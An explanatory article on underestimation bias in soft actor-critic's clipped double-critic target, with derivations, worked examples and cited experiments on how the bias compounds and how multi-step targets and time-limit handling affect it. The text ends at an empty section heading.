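# Underestimation of action values in soft actor-critic with two critics, and its measurement against Monte Carlo returns

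## What does soft actor-critic estimate, and why does it train two critics?

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is a reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning that it learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It handles continuous actions, such as how much torque to apply at each joint of a walking robot. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic* in January 2018. One neural network, the actor, chooses the actions. Two more, the critics, each estimate how much reward an action will lead to, and SAC learns from the smaller estimate. This protects against values that are too high but tends to give values that are too low, though whether and by how much this happens depends on the task and the training settings.

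### Values, and how a program learns them

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent (the learning program) observes a state s, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot, and takes an action a. The environment then produces a number, the reward r, and a new state s′. The policy, π, is the rule that picks actions. SAC's policy is random. It gives a probability distribution over actions for each state, and the agent draws an action from that distribution.

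The goal is a high total of rewards over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the discounted total is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The true action value depends on the policy, so it can change even when the environment stays the same. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the usual setting for SAC, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of 100.

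One way to learn Q would be to play out many episodes and average their returns, which is slow. The alternative rests on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π at s′

Temporal-difference learning turns this into a training rule. It takes a single observed transition (s, a, r, s′), computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′) from the current estimate of Q, and moves Q(s, a) towards that target. Using the estimate at the next state in the target is called bootstrapping. It allows learning from single steps, but an error in the estimated value at s′ passes into the estimate at s.

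A replay buffer and target networks make this workable with neural networks. The replay buffer stores past transitions so that the algorithm can reuse them. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, December 2018) kept a million transitions and drew 256 at random for each update. Old transitions stay usable because r and s′ depend on the environment and not on the policy that chose a. A target network is a slowly updated copy of a critic that supplies the value at s′. Without it, every change to the critic would immediately change the value the critic is learning to match. In SAC the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the live network after each update, so it takes about 138 updates to close half of any gap.

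### The soft action value

SAC's critics estimate a "soft" action value, which includes the policy's entropy as well as reward. Entropy measures how random the policy is in a given state, and is defined as the average of −log π(a|s) over actions drawn from the policy. SAC maximises reward plus α times entropy, where the temperature α sets the weight on entropy. The entropy term is meant to keep the agent exploring and stop it from settling too early on one way of doing the task.

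The soft action value adds these entropy terms to the return, with H₁ standing for the policy's entropy one step later, H₂ two steps later, and so on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ(r₁ + αH₁) + γ²(r₂ + αH₂) + … ]

The soft action value Q(s, a) leaves out H₀, the entropy of the current state, because the action a is already fixed. That entropy enters only in the soft state value, V(s) = E[Q(s, a)] + αH(π(·|s)), which averages over the actions available in s. Achiam (2020), in *Spinning Up Documentation*, a teaching text from OpenAI, calls this arrangement "a little bit arbitrary" and warns that papers differ. The convergence proof in the appendix of the December 2018 paper adds the next state's entropy to the reward but omits the factors γ and α, which have to be restored before anyone compares a critic with observed returns.

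The entropy terms, often called bonuses, can be negative. For continuous actions, π(a|s) is a probability density, which exceeds 1 when the policy concentrates on a narrow range of actions, making −log π negative. The standard target entropy in SAC is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A policy at that target receives a small penalty at every step, so its soft action value is lower than its plain one.

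### One update of SAC

In the December 2018 version, which is the one now in common use, an update goes as follows.

1. Draw a transition (s, a, r, s′) from the replay buffer (in practice, a batch of 256).
2. Sample a next action a′ from the current policy at s′. What the agent actually did next when it collected the data plays no part.
3. Evaluate both target critics, written Q̄₁ and Q̄₂, at (s′, a′) and keep the smaller number.
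4. Subtract α log π(a′|s′), which is a one-sample estimate of the entropy term, then discount and add the reward: y = r + γ[ min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]. If the episode ended at s′, y is just r.
5. Move both critics towards the same y, by a gradient step on the squared error (Qᵢ(s, a) − y)².
6. Sample a fresh action ã at s from the policy and adjust the actor to raise min(Q₁(s, ã), Q₂(s, ã)) − α log π(ã|s), this time using the live critics.
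7. Raise α if the policy's entropy is below its target, and lower it if the entropy is above.
8. Move each target critic 0.5% of the way towards its live counterpart.

As a made-up example of steps 3 and 4, suppose the reward is 1, the target critics give 50 and 48, α is 0.2 and log π(a′|s′) is 1.5. The target uses only the lower critic value, so it is 1 + 0.99 × (48 − 0.3), or 48.22.

The minimum of the two critics' estimates appears in both the critics' target and the actor's objective. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) write the losses the same way in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*. Both critics train on the same target, so they differ mostly because of their random starting weights, and those differences need not be large.

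When step 7 changes α, every soft action value the critics estimate changes too, even if the policy and the rewards stay the same. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes learning the reward part and the entropy part as two separate value functions, so that updates to α no longer disturb the targets.

The January 2018 version differed in two ways that matter when reading older results. First, it had an extra network for the soft state value V, with its own target copy. This network learned from the smaller of the two critics' estimates, and the critics bootstrapped from its target copy, so the minimum affected them only indirectly. By December, Haarnoja and colleagues had found the extra network unnecessary and dropped it. Second, the January version did not adjust the temperature automatically. Users scaled the rewards by hand for each task, which had the same effect as setting α.

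### Why a second critic

The second critic is there to deal with bias, which is a critic's estimate minus the true value of the agent's current policy, rather than of the best possible one. If a critic outputs 180 where the true value is 200, the bias is −20 and the critic underestimates; a positive bias is overestimation. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) similarly defines overestimation against the true value of the policy that the estimates imply. For SAC, the true value has to be the soft value, since that is what the critics learn.

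In 2018 the concern was positive bias, which was known from Q-learning, an older algorithm for problems with a finite list of actions. Its target uses the highest estimated value at the next state, r + γ max Q(s′, ·). Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that noise in the estimates can make this target too high on average. Suppose five actions are all truly worth 10, and each estimate has an independent random error, uniform between −1 and +1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five averages 10.67, because the maximum selects the estimate with the highest error. In general, with n equally good actions and errors uniform between −ε and ε, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. The overestimation is largest in this case, where the actions are equally good, and zero if one action is so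 much better than the rest that the errors cannot change the order.

Overestimation also occurred in a simulated robot task with five movements and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. No true value could be above 1, but one of the function approximators frequently learned values that were too high by 10 or more.

The standard remedy for overestimation comes from van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), which uses one estimate to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, an action chosen because the first estimate was too high will not tend to be overvalued by the second. The abstract notes that this method can sometimes underestimate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) applied the idea to DQN, the deep Q-network that had learned to play Atari games. Their Double DQN needs no additional network,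 because the live network chooses the action and DQN's existing target network evaluates it. On six Atari games, DQN's values were well above the returns its policy achieved, and Double DQN's were much closer. The target network is only a delayed copy of the live one, so the two estimates are not fully separate, and the 2015 paper describes the remedy as partial.

SAC never takes a maximum over a list of actions, because a continuous action space has no list. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, argued that the actor brings the maximum back in. It climbs the critic's estimates, errors included, and so drifts towards actions whose values are too high. Their proof compares two small updates from the same policy, one that follows the slope of the critic and an ideal one that follows the slope of the true values. For a small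 enough step,

critic's value of the learned policy ≥ critic's value of the ideal policy ≥ true value of the ideal policy ≥ true value of the learned policy.

The outer two inequalities hold because each policy update raises the value function it follows at least as much as the other update does. The middle one is an assumption that the critic is not already too low on average. Without it the conclusion doesn't follow, so the proof gives no reason to expect overestimation from a critic that something else has pushed below the true values. The proof also covers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, so it applies to SAC's random policy only by analogy.

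Fujimoto and colleagues observed this overestimation in practice when they trained DDPG, an earlier actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy and one critic, on two simulated walking and hopping tasks. Its value estimates rose clearly above the discounted returns from actual rollouts. They then tried the Double DQN remedy, evaluating the current actor's action with the target critic, but it overestimated about as much as DDPG did. The actor changes slowly, in small gradient steps, so the current and target networks stay too similar to give independent estimates, and the target critic still contains the errors that the actor has exploited in the current one.

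The 2010 scheme, adapted to two actor-critic pairs in which each critic evaluates the actions of the other pair's actor, worked better but did not eliminate overestimation. The critics are not independent, because they learn from the same replay buffer and appear in each other's targets. In some states, the second critic's estimate, which was meant to correct the first's, was higher. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the smaller of the two estimates, a method they named clipped double Q-learning. To save computation, they kept a single actor and trained both critics on one shared target, as SAC does. They also argued that because the smaller of two noisy estimates tends to be lower where the noise is greater, the method steers the actor towards states where the critics' estimates are less noisy.

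TD3 combined taking the minimum of two critics' estimates with two other changes to DDPG. Removing only the minimum shows how much it contributed. The scores are average returns late in training, over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

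In the experiments that established the use of the minimum of two critics, it gave a large gain on three tasks but none on HalfCheetah. The actor-critic version of Double DQN scored 10,307 on HalfCheetah, more than TD3, despite its overestimation.

Haarnoja and colleagues adopted two critics in their January 2018 paper to reduce positive bias when the actor improves. They reported that SAC could learn to control even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using one critic, but that two sped up training considerably, especially on the harder tasks. These results come from the networks and training settings of the time, and they measure returns rather than the accuracy of the critics.

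Fujimoto and colleagues knew that taking the minimum of the two critics might push values too low. They judged this "far preferable to overestimation bias", because the actor avoids actions with low estimated values, so underestimation does not spread through the policy update the way overestimation does. That reasoning covers only the actor. The critics' target also uses the minimum, so a value that is too low at s′ lowers the value at s through bootstrapping, whichever actions the actor prefers.

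## Why does taking the smaller of two estimates give a value that is too low?

The smaller of two noisy estimates is below their average, so if the average is right, the smaller one is too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes SAC's target as deliberately pessimistic and tending to underestimate. The more the two critics differ, the further the target falls below their average. The actor has the opposite effect, because it moves towards actions with high estimates, some of which are high by mistake. A single target can therefore be too low or too high.

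### Half the gap between the critics

For any two numbers x and y,

min(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2

The smaller of two numbers equals their mean minus half the gap between them. If the target critics give 50 and 48, the mean is 49, half the gap is 1, and the minimum is 48. Half the gap is also the standard deviation of the two numbers, since each lies that far from the mean. Clipped double Q-learning takes the minimum, so it uses the mean of the two critics' estimates minus one standard deviation.

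*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin et al., 2019) derives, for SAC and TD3, that the smaller of two estimates equals their mean minus their population standard deviation. If a method's pessimism level β is the number of standard deviations it subtracts from the mean, the minimum has β = 1 and a plain average has β = 0. For two critics, the sample standard deviation is 1.41 times as large as the population one, so in software that computes the sample version, the minimum corresponds to β of about 0.71.

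The smaller of two estimates is below their mean by half the gap between them, so the size of the correction depends only on that gap. If the gap averages 4 over a batch, the minimum averages exactly 2 below the critics' mean, whatever the distribution of their errors. If the true value is 40 and both critics output 50, the minimum is also 50 and the overestimate stays in the target.

Predicting the shift in advance takes a model of those errors. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the two critics' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The difference between the errors then has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The average size of a zero-mean Gaussian variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, and half of that is the shift:

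expected shift = −σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

If the two critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the smaller estimate is on average 0.564σ below the true value. With σ = 10, that is 5.64 too low, and discounting by 0.99 makes the target about 5.6 too low. Doubling σ doubles the underestimation, which quantifies Fujimoto and colleagues' argument that taking the minimum favours states with less noisy estimates.

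Ciosek and colleagues call the minimum an approximate lower confidence bound, meaning that the true value probably exceeds it. The bound is loose because the minimum is above the true value whenever both errors are positive. This happens a quarter of the time if the errors are independent with zero mean, and 43% of the time if their correlation is 0.9.

### Why the two critics make similar errors

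In SAC, the correlation between the two critics' errors is unlikely to be near zero. *Deep Double Q-learning* points out that clipped double Q-learning gives both critics the same target, trains them on the same minibatches and has them evaluate the same next action. If the target for some transition is 5 too high, both critics move towards a value that is 5 too high.

Chen (2020) shows in *Decorrelated Double Q-learning* that the gap between two critics stored as tables shrinks with every update. Each update moves both critics the same fraction of the way to the same target, so the gap shrinks by that fraction. With a step of 10%, 44 updates for one state and action leave about 1% of the original gap.

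Training does not fully close the gap between the estimates of two neural network critics, because an update for one state also changes the estimates at other states, and these changes differ between networks with different weights.

Correlation between the critics shrinks the shift, which is −0.399σ at ρ = 0.5, −0.178σ at ρ = 0.9 and −0.056σ at ρ = 0.99. Two identical critics would produce no shift, and SAC would then behave as if it had one critic. Similarity between the critics therefore limits underestimation but also weakens the second critic's protection against overestimation. It does not make the estimates more accurate, since σ can stay as large as before.

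*Deep Double Q-learning* varied this similarity on 57 Atari games, using unclipped double Q-learning. Pairs of value functions that shared all their hidden layers overestimated the most. Pairs that shared only the early layers overestimated less, and fully separate networks overestimated least; both of these often underestimated. On a subset of 11 games, giving each value function its own replay buffer lowered the estimates further. These results do not test the formula, because none of the algorithms takes a minimum, but they support the idea that shared weights and shared data make the two functions' errors more alike and their estimates higher.

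Chen added a penalty to an actor-critic method to make the critics' last hidden layers less alike. Over five runs per task, the method scored 5,265 on Ant, where TD3 scored 4,373, and 4,129 on Walker2d, where TD3 scored 4,583. These scores are weak evidence about the role of ρ, because similar hidden layers are not the same as correlated errors and Chen also changed the formula for the target.

### The actor's opposing effect

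The calculation so far assumes that the action is chosen without using the estimates, but SAC's actor chooses actions using those estimates. A made-up example shows how much this matters. In one state, every action has the same true value, and each critic's error for each action is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independent across actions. The actor picks the action whose smaller estimate is highest, which is what SAC's actor objective rewards if the entropy term is ignored. The table gives the average bias of the resulting estimate, in units of σ.

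| Actions | One critic | Two critics, ρ = 0 | Two critics, ρ = 0.5 | Two critics, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.564 | −0.399 | −0.178 |
| 2 | +0.564 | −0.099 | +0.118 | +0.377 |
| 3 | +0.846 | +0.128 | +0.375 | +0.654 |

With one action, the full shift remains. With two actions and independent critics, each action's smaller estimate still averages −0.564σ, but the higher of these two smaller estimates averages 0.465σ more, which nearly cancels the shift. A third action makes the estimate too high. Taking the minimum lowers the estimate in every row, so it protects against overestimation but does not guarantee underestimation.

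When the two critics' errors are correlated, the bias can become positive with fewer actions. With two actions, it turns positive once the correlation ρ exceeds about 0.24. An error that both critics share passes through the minimum unchanged, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate less, and the actor's choice of the highest-valued action raises it more.

The errors do not have to be Gaussian for this to happen. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) prove an exact formula for the bias when errors are uniformly distributed between −τ and τ and all actions are equally good, for any number of critics. With two critics, the bias before discounting is −0.333τ for one action, −0.067τ for two and +0.086τ for three. In units of the standard deviation, these are −0.577, −0.115 and +0.148, close to the Gaussian figures. With eight actions, two critics overestimate by 0.40τ, compared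 with 0.78τ for one critic.

The bias falls towards −τ as the number of critics grows. A later theorem covers minima over random subsets of a larger group of critics. Lan and colleagues made their value functions nearly independent by picking one at random for each update and training it on its own minibatch. SAC trains both critics at once on the same batch, so the independence assumption fits it less well.

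The made-up case gives the actor more opportunity to exploit critic errors than it usually has. When one action is truly much better than the rest, noise rarely changes the actor's choice, and the result moves back towards the one-action row. SAC's actor also takes small gradient steps instead of searching every action, and the entropy term discourages it from concentrating on a single peak. The action space is continuous, but a network gives similar errors to similar actions, so the actor does not get infinitely many independent chances to find a high error. The number of actions in the table is best read as a stand-in for how strongly the actor exploits errors, and the sign of the bias depends on that strength.

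### The double estimator is a different case

Van Hasselt's lemma that double estimators are biased downward does not prove that SAC underestimates. It concerns a scheme in which one set of estimates, A, picks the action and an independent set, B, values it. If both sets are unbiased, the result is on average no higher than the value of the best action, and strictly lower if A has some chance of picking a worse one. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and noise makes A pick the worse one 20% of the time. The estimate then averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8.

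This argument does not involve a minimum. The lemma compares the estimate with the value of the best action, and the estimate is lower because the chosen action is sometimes worse and B's estimate of that action is correct on average. Bias in an actor-critic method is measured against the value of the action actually chosen, and the double estimator has no bias by that measure. If all the actions are equally good, it has no bias by either measure, so its entry would be 0 in every row of the table.

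Van Hasselt's roulette experiment comes close to that situation. A player chooses among 170 bets, almost all with the same expected loss of about 5 cents per dollar, or leaves the table for a reward of $0. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning with one of the two learning-rate schedules tested valued every bet at more than $20. Double Q-learning avoided this overestimation without significantly underestimating the values.

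Jiang, Xie and Yang (2021), in *Action Candidate Based Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks*, set out how the estimators compare on average:

single estimator ≥ true maximum ≥ double estimator ≥ clipped double estimator

The single estimator is the maximum of one set of estimates. The clipped estimator is the smaller of the single estimator's value and the double estimator's value. The final inequality holds whatever the errors are, because the smaller of two numbers cannot exceed either of them. Jiang and colleagues also quote an upper limit on the single estimator's bias, which is 1.41σ for three equally noisy actions. The actual bias in the Gaussian case is 0.846σ, so the limit is loose.

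This ordering does not carry over to SAC, because it requires one set of estimates that was not used to choose the action. Suppose the action is chosen using one of two independent critics and then valued at the smaller of their two estimates. In the made-up case, the bias is −0.564σ, −0.282σ and −0.183σ for one, two and three actions. It stays negative for any number of actions, because the minimum can never exceed the estimate of the critic that was not used to choose. TD3 is similar, since its actor is trained on only the first critic, although its critics are far from independent. SAC's actor is trained on the minimum of both, so both sets of estimates affect the choice, and the same two critics can give a bias of +0.128σ with three actions.

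### How well the published formulas hold up

Several papers state the bias of a clipped target in closed form. With equal error sizes and a mean error μ that both critics share, the expression, before discounting, is

bias = μ − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

*Hybrid TD3* (Tran, Canh and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robot arms, sets the correlation ρ to zero, which gives an expected minimum of μ − σ/√π, and acknowledges that independence is an idealisation. *AWD3* (2021) keeps the correlation and calls the assumption of independence "not adequate", since both critics learn from the same transitions. If the true correlation is 0.9, the independent formula overstates the shift caused by the minimum by a factor of about 3.2.

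The assumption that each critic's error averages zero has a similar problem. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that it contradicts the bias being studied, because a critic with zero-mean errors is unbiased. The objection is right about critics partway through training, which have already learned from shifted targets. It is too strong for a single target, because the minimum of two unbiased estimates can be biased. So −0.564σ is the bias that one minimum adds when the errors are independent, and the total bias also includes μ, each critic's mean error.

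Saglam and colleagues then assume that μ is positive, because DDPG's single critic overestimates. Under this assumption, underestimation occurs only if the noise σ exceeds μ√(π/(1 − ρ)). The threshold is 1.8μ for independent critics, 5.6μ at a correlation of 0.9 and 17.7μ at 0.99. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) concludes that highly correlated critics do not underestimate.

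That conclusion depends on the sign of μ. Two identical critics have a bias of exactly μ, so both underestimate if earlier targets have pushed them below the true value. Evidence from DDPG does not establish the sign of μ for critics trained on a minimum. Saglam and colleagues also measure errors from the optimal value Q*, whereas bias is defined relative to the value of the current policy. By their measure, a critic that exactly estimates the value of a suboptimal policy would count as underestimating, because that value is below Q*.

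They checked TD3's estimates against returns from rollouts. The estimates began too high and fell below the returns early in training. They attribute this to exploration, which exposes the agent to more varied rewards and so increases σ. This is plausible but does not follow from the formula, because σ measures the error in the estimates, and a critic can learn widely varying rewards accurately. A fall in μ would produce the same pattern.

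Tran and colleagues report the clearest case in which the closed form fails to predict the sign of the bias. They used it to rank five methods that had to choose both a discrete mode and continuous joint velocities. Two were built on SAC and discarded the highest value estimates instead of taking a minimum. These two ranked just above the method with the strongest underestimation, but in the experiments they overestimated substantially, as did a SAC baseline. The bias of the method built on TD3 stayed near zero or slightly below.

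One explanation in the paper is that the SAC-based methods lack clipped double Q-learning, but the paper defines its SAC baseline with the minimum of two critics in both the target and the actor's objective. Its other explanation fits better. The theorem considers only the target, but the actor also adds error. That error is part of μ in the formula, and the theorem assumes μ is the same for every method. The experiments covered four tasks with four runs each, in scenes whose objects, masses and friction changed every episode, so they are weak evidence about standard benchmarks.

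The closed form is thus reliable for the gap between the minimum and the critics' mean, but it does not explain μ. μ depends on the actor and on what the critics have learned from earlier targets. The effect of those targets can accumulate over many updates until it is much larger than the shift in any single update.

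## How does a small error in each update grow into a large bias?

Each estimate a critic makes becomes part of the target for the estimate one step earlier, so an error that recurs in every target adds up over the rest of the trajectory. At a discount factor of 0.99, if each update makes the next-state value 1 too low, the learned value ends up 99 too low. Overestimates grow in the same way. The sign of the final bias also depends on how fast the policy improves, how the code handles time limits and how many updates it makes per step.

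### The compounding formula

Hold the policy fixed, and suppose that the minimum of the two target critics is always below their mean by the same amount c. Suppose also that both critics fit their shared target exactly, and call their bias b. The value at the next state then carries the bias b, the minimum takes off another c, and discounting multiplies the result by γ:

b = γ(b − c), which gives b = −γc/(1 − γ)

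At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, and at γ = 0.999 it is 999.

In a hypothetical task that pays a reward of 5 at every step and never ends, the true value is 500 with a discount factor of 0.99 (ignoring entropy terms). Suppose each critic's error has a standard deviation of σ = 1. If the errors are independent, taking the minimum lowers each target by c = 0.564 on average, before discounting, and the learned value settles at about 444, which is 56 too low. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, c falls to 0.126 and the learned value is about 12.5 too low, or 2.5% of the true value.

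In the second case the two critics differ by only 0.25 on average, although both are 12.5 too low. They learn from the same target, so both accumulate the same bias, and it cancels out of their difference. A small difference between the critics is therefore not evidence that their bias is small.

The bias builds up gradually. If the live critics matched their targets immediately, and the target networks moved 0.5% of the way toward the live critics after each update, the bias would reach half its final size after about 13,900 updates. Real critics are slower, but most SAC experiments run for a million updates or more, which leaves plenty of time for the bias to build up.

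### What a constant error leaves out

The shift c varies from state to state. The general version of the formula adds up the shifts at the states the policy goes on to visit, where c₁ is the shift one step later, c₂ the shift two steps later, and so on:

b = −E[ γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + … ]

At γ = 0.99, half of the total weight falls on the first 69 steps. If the episode ends, the sum stops there, so the factor is 39 instead of 99 when 50 bootstrapped steps remain.

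Treating c as constant also hides the actor's effect on the sign of the error. In the earlier made-up example with three equally good actions and independent critics, the estimate for the chosen action was 0.128σ too high. If that error recurs at every step, it accumulates to an overestimate of about 12.7σ.

The error may also grow with the values themselves, because larger values leave room for larger mistakes. If each next-state value is 1% too low, rather than too low by a fixed amount, the learned value in the example task settles at 251, about half of the true 500. This is only a calculation, but it shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions about c.

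### Residual errors add up in the same way

Fujimoto and colleagues reached a more general result by a different route. A neural network never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, and each update leaves some residual error δ, which is positive when the estimate is below its target. Substituting the equation into itself step after step gives

Q(s₀, a₀) = E[ (r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + … ]

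So the critic learns the expected return minus the discounted sum of future residuals, whatever causes them. The compounding formula is the special case in which every residual, measured against the target without the minimum, equals γc.

Residuals that are positive as often as negative largely cancel, while residuals with a constant sign accumulate. Song, Park and Lee (2026) proved in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* that if each update adds zero-mean noise of typical size σ, the root-mean-square error of the learned values stays below σ/√(1 − γ²) in the long run, which is 7.1σ at γ = 0.99. A constant error of size σ in every target would grow to 100σ at the same γ. So a small systematic shift, such as the one from taking the minimum of the two critics, can cause more error in the learned values than much larger random errors.

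Fujimoto and colleagues also compared a fixed policy with a learning one on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the policy fixed, the value estimates converged to similar levels whether the target networks fully copied the live networks at each update or moved only 10% or 1% of the way toward them. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast target updates made the values diverge. The formula assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover a learning policy, where the actor exploits the critic's errors and can make them grow.

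### Multi-step targets shrink the factor

A one-step target uses one observed reward and then an estimate. An n-step target uses n observed rewards and bootstraps only after that, so the shift enters once every n steps:

b = −γⁿc/(1 − γⁿ)

The table applies this to the example with σ = 1, assuming that σ does not change with n.

| Steps | Factor | Bias, independent critics | Bias, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
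| 1 | 99 | −55.9 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 49.3 | −27.8 | −6.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 | −10.9 | −2.4 |
| 32 | 2.6 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested the idea on a "combination lock", a chain of up to 4,096 states where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained DQN on fixed datasets that covered the whole chain. As the chain grew, performance fell faster with one-step targets than with 64-step targets, and the values learned with one-step targets had high errors. The correct values are the same for both kinds of target, so the test isolates the number of bootstrapping steps well. It does not involve an actor or a minimum of two critics.

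*The Effect of Multi-step Methods on Overestimation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that in DDPG, which tends to overestimate, targets covering more steps had lower values. A smaller factor multiplying a positive error would produce this pattern, but so would a different effect, which is the main drawback of multi-step targets.

SAC's one-step target stays valid for replayed data because the next action comes from the current policy. An n-step target also includes rewards from later actions in the buffer, which older policies chose. If the policy has improved since then, the target is too low. Suppose the old policy in the example task earned 4 per step and the current one earns 5. A five-step target would then contain four outdated rewards, and the learned value would settle near 420. That is a bias of −80, which is worse than the −56 that the longer target was meant to reduce.

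### Two attempts to combine multi-step targets with SAC

Łyskawa, Lewandowski and Wawrzyński (2025), in *SACn*, corrected for old actions with importance sampling, weighting each stored sequence by how likely the current policy is to choose its actions, relative to the policy that chose them. They found that in plain SAC, the current policy was less likely to choose the stored action for well over half the samples. Some of the ratios were so large that they overflowed 32-bit numbers. SACn therefore caps the weights, by default at the 75th percentile of the batch, and divides them by the largest one. The cap keeps training stable but leaves some off-policy bias.

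SACn averages the losses for all target lengths from 1 to n, so the short targets still contribute. With equal weights, a maximum length of 32 would give a factor of about 5.7 instead of 2.6. SACn also averages over several sampled actions when it estimates entropy, because a sum of many one-sample entropy terms is noisy.

The scores below are average returns at the end of a million steps, over nine runs.

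| Task | SAC | SACn, n = 4 | SACn, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,941 | 3,265 | 3,908 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,439 | 10,325 | 9,939 |
| Hopper | 2,711 | 2,629 | 2,517 |
| Swimmer | 315 | 339 | 354 |
| Walker2d | 4,442 | 4,503 | 5,606 |

The gains are clear on Walker2d and Swimmer and absent on Ant and Hopper. Swimmer was the only task with a discount factor of 0.999, which makes the one-step factor ten times larger, so a gain there is consistent with errors compounding. But Łyskawa and colleagues reported only returns and did not compare the critics' estimates with rollouts.

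Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) left out the correction in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Their method samples sequences of 32 to 256 steps from the buffer and trains the critics on λ-returns, which average targets of every length and put more weight on long ones as λ rises. Ignoring the end of the sequence, the compounding factor for these targets is roughly γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, it falls from about 50 at λ = 0.5 to about 5 at λ = 0.95, the lowest and highest values of λ they tried.

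One study compared SAC with six alternative critics and reference algorithms on fourteen tasks, using about 27,000 training runs with random hyperparameters. On the seven continuous-action tasks, the replayed λ-return critic had the largest share of well-performing settings and the highest peak score. On the seven discrete-action tasks, no alternative clearly beat SAC.

The evidence in this study is mixed on whether a smaller bias explains the gain. The implementation takes the minimum of the two critics for continuous actions but their mean for discrete ones. Using the mean removes the shift that the minimum would introduce at each update, which would fit the absence of a gain on the discrete tasks. However, scores stayed flat or fell slightly as λ rose, although the compounding factor should have shrunk tenfold. The replayed λ-return critic also used larger batches and a different update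 schedule from SAC, and Kleuker and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole combination. They did not measure critic bias, so its role in these results remains an inference.

### Critics that start low and trail the policy

A newly initialized critic outputs values near zero. If the policy's true value is 500, the critic starts 500 too low, and it closes that gap no faster than the compounded shift builds up. In the simple model above, with the policy held fixed and no minimum taken over the two critics, the estimate is still about 41 too low after 50,000 updates.

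The critic also falls behind again whenever the policy improves. If the true value rises steadily by 500 over 100,000 steps, with one update per step, the critic trails by about 100. If the same rise takes a million steps, it trails by about 10, close to the bias from taking the minimum of the two critics at a correlation of 0.95. The lag can also make the critic too high for a while, when it starts at zero on a task with negative rewards or when the policy suddenly gets worse.

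Łyskawa and colleagues give this lag as one reason for their method, which they recommend at very large γ to reduce the bias from the target critic's delayed training. Their experiments do not separate the effect of lag from the other effects. The figures here are calculated from a one-state model, and the claim that lag explains some of the underestimation in SAC is an inference.

### Time limits treated as the end of the task

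Most simulated walking tasks stop after 1,000 steps, although the robot could keep going. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if the aim is to behave well indefinitely, the target at the cut-off should still be r + γ times the next value. Only a real ending, such as a fall, should reduce it to r. If the code treats a cut-off as a real ending, the critic is trained as if all reward stopped at that arbitrary moment.

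In the example task, the state does not indicate the time, so the one transition in a thousand that ends the task cannot be predicted from the state. The critic therefore learns the value of a task with a 0.1% chance of ending at each step, which is 455 instead of 500. This bias of −45 is nearly as large as the bias from taking the minimum of independent critics. With negative rewards, the same mistake would make the values too high.

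Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping at the time limit mainly with PPO, an algorithm that learns from fresh data. On Hopper and Walker2d, agents that trained this way on 300-step episodes did much better in long evaluations than standard PPO. In a small grid world with Q-learning and a replay buffer, performance without the fix deteriorated quickly as the buffer grew, and the fix removed most of that effect. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the limit more often.

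None of these experiments measured the bias of SAC's critics, so only the arithmetic supports the link to underestimation in SAC. Kleuker and colleagues' code bootstraps at cut-offs, which rules out this cause in their results. Time limits can also distort the Monte Carlo rollouts used to measure bias, even when training handles the limits correctly.

### High replay ratios can drive values upward

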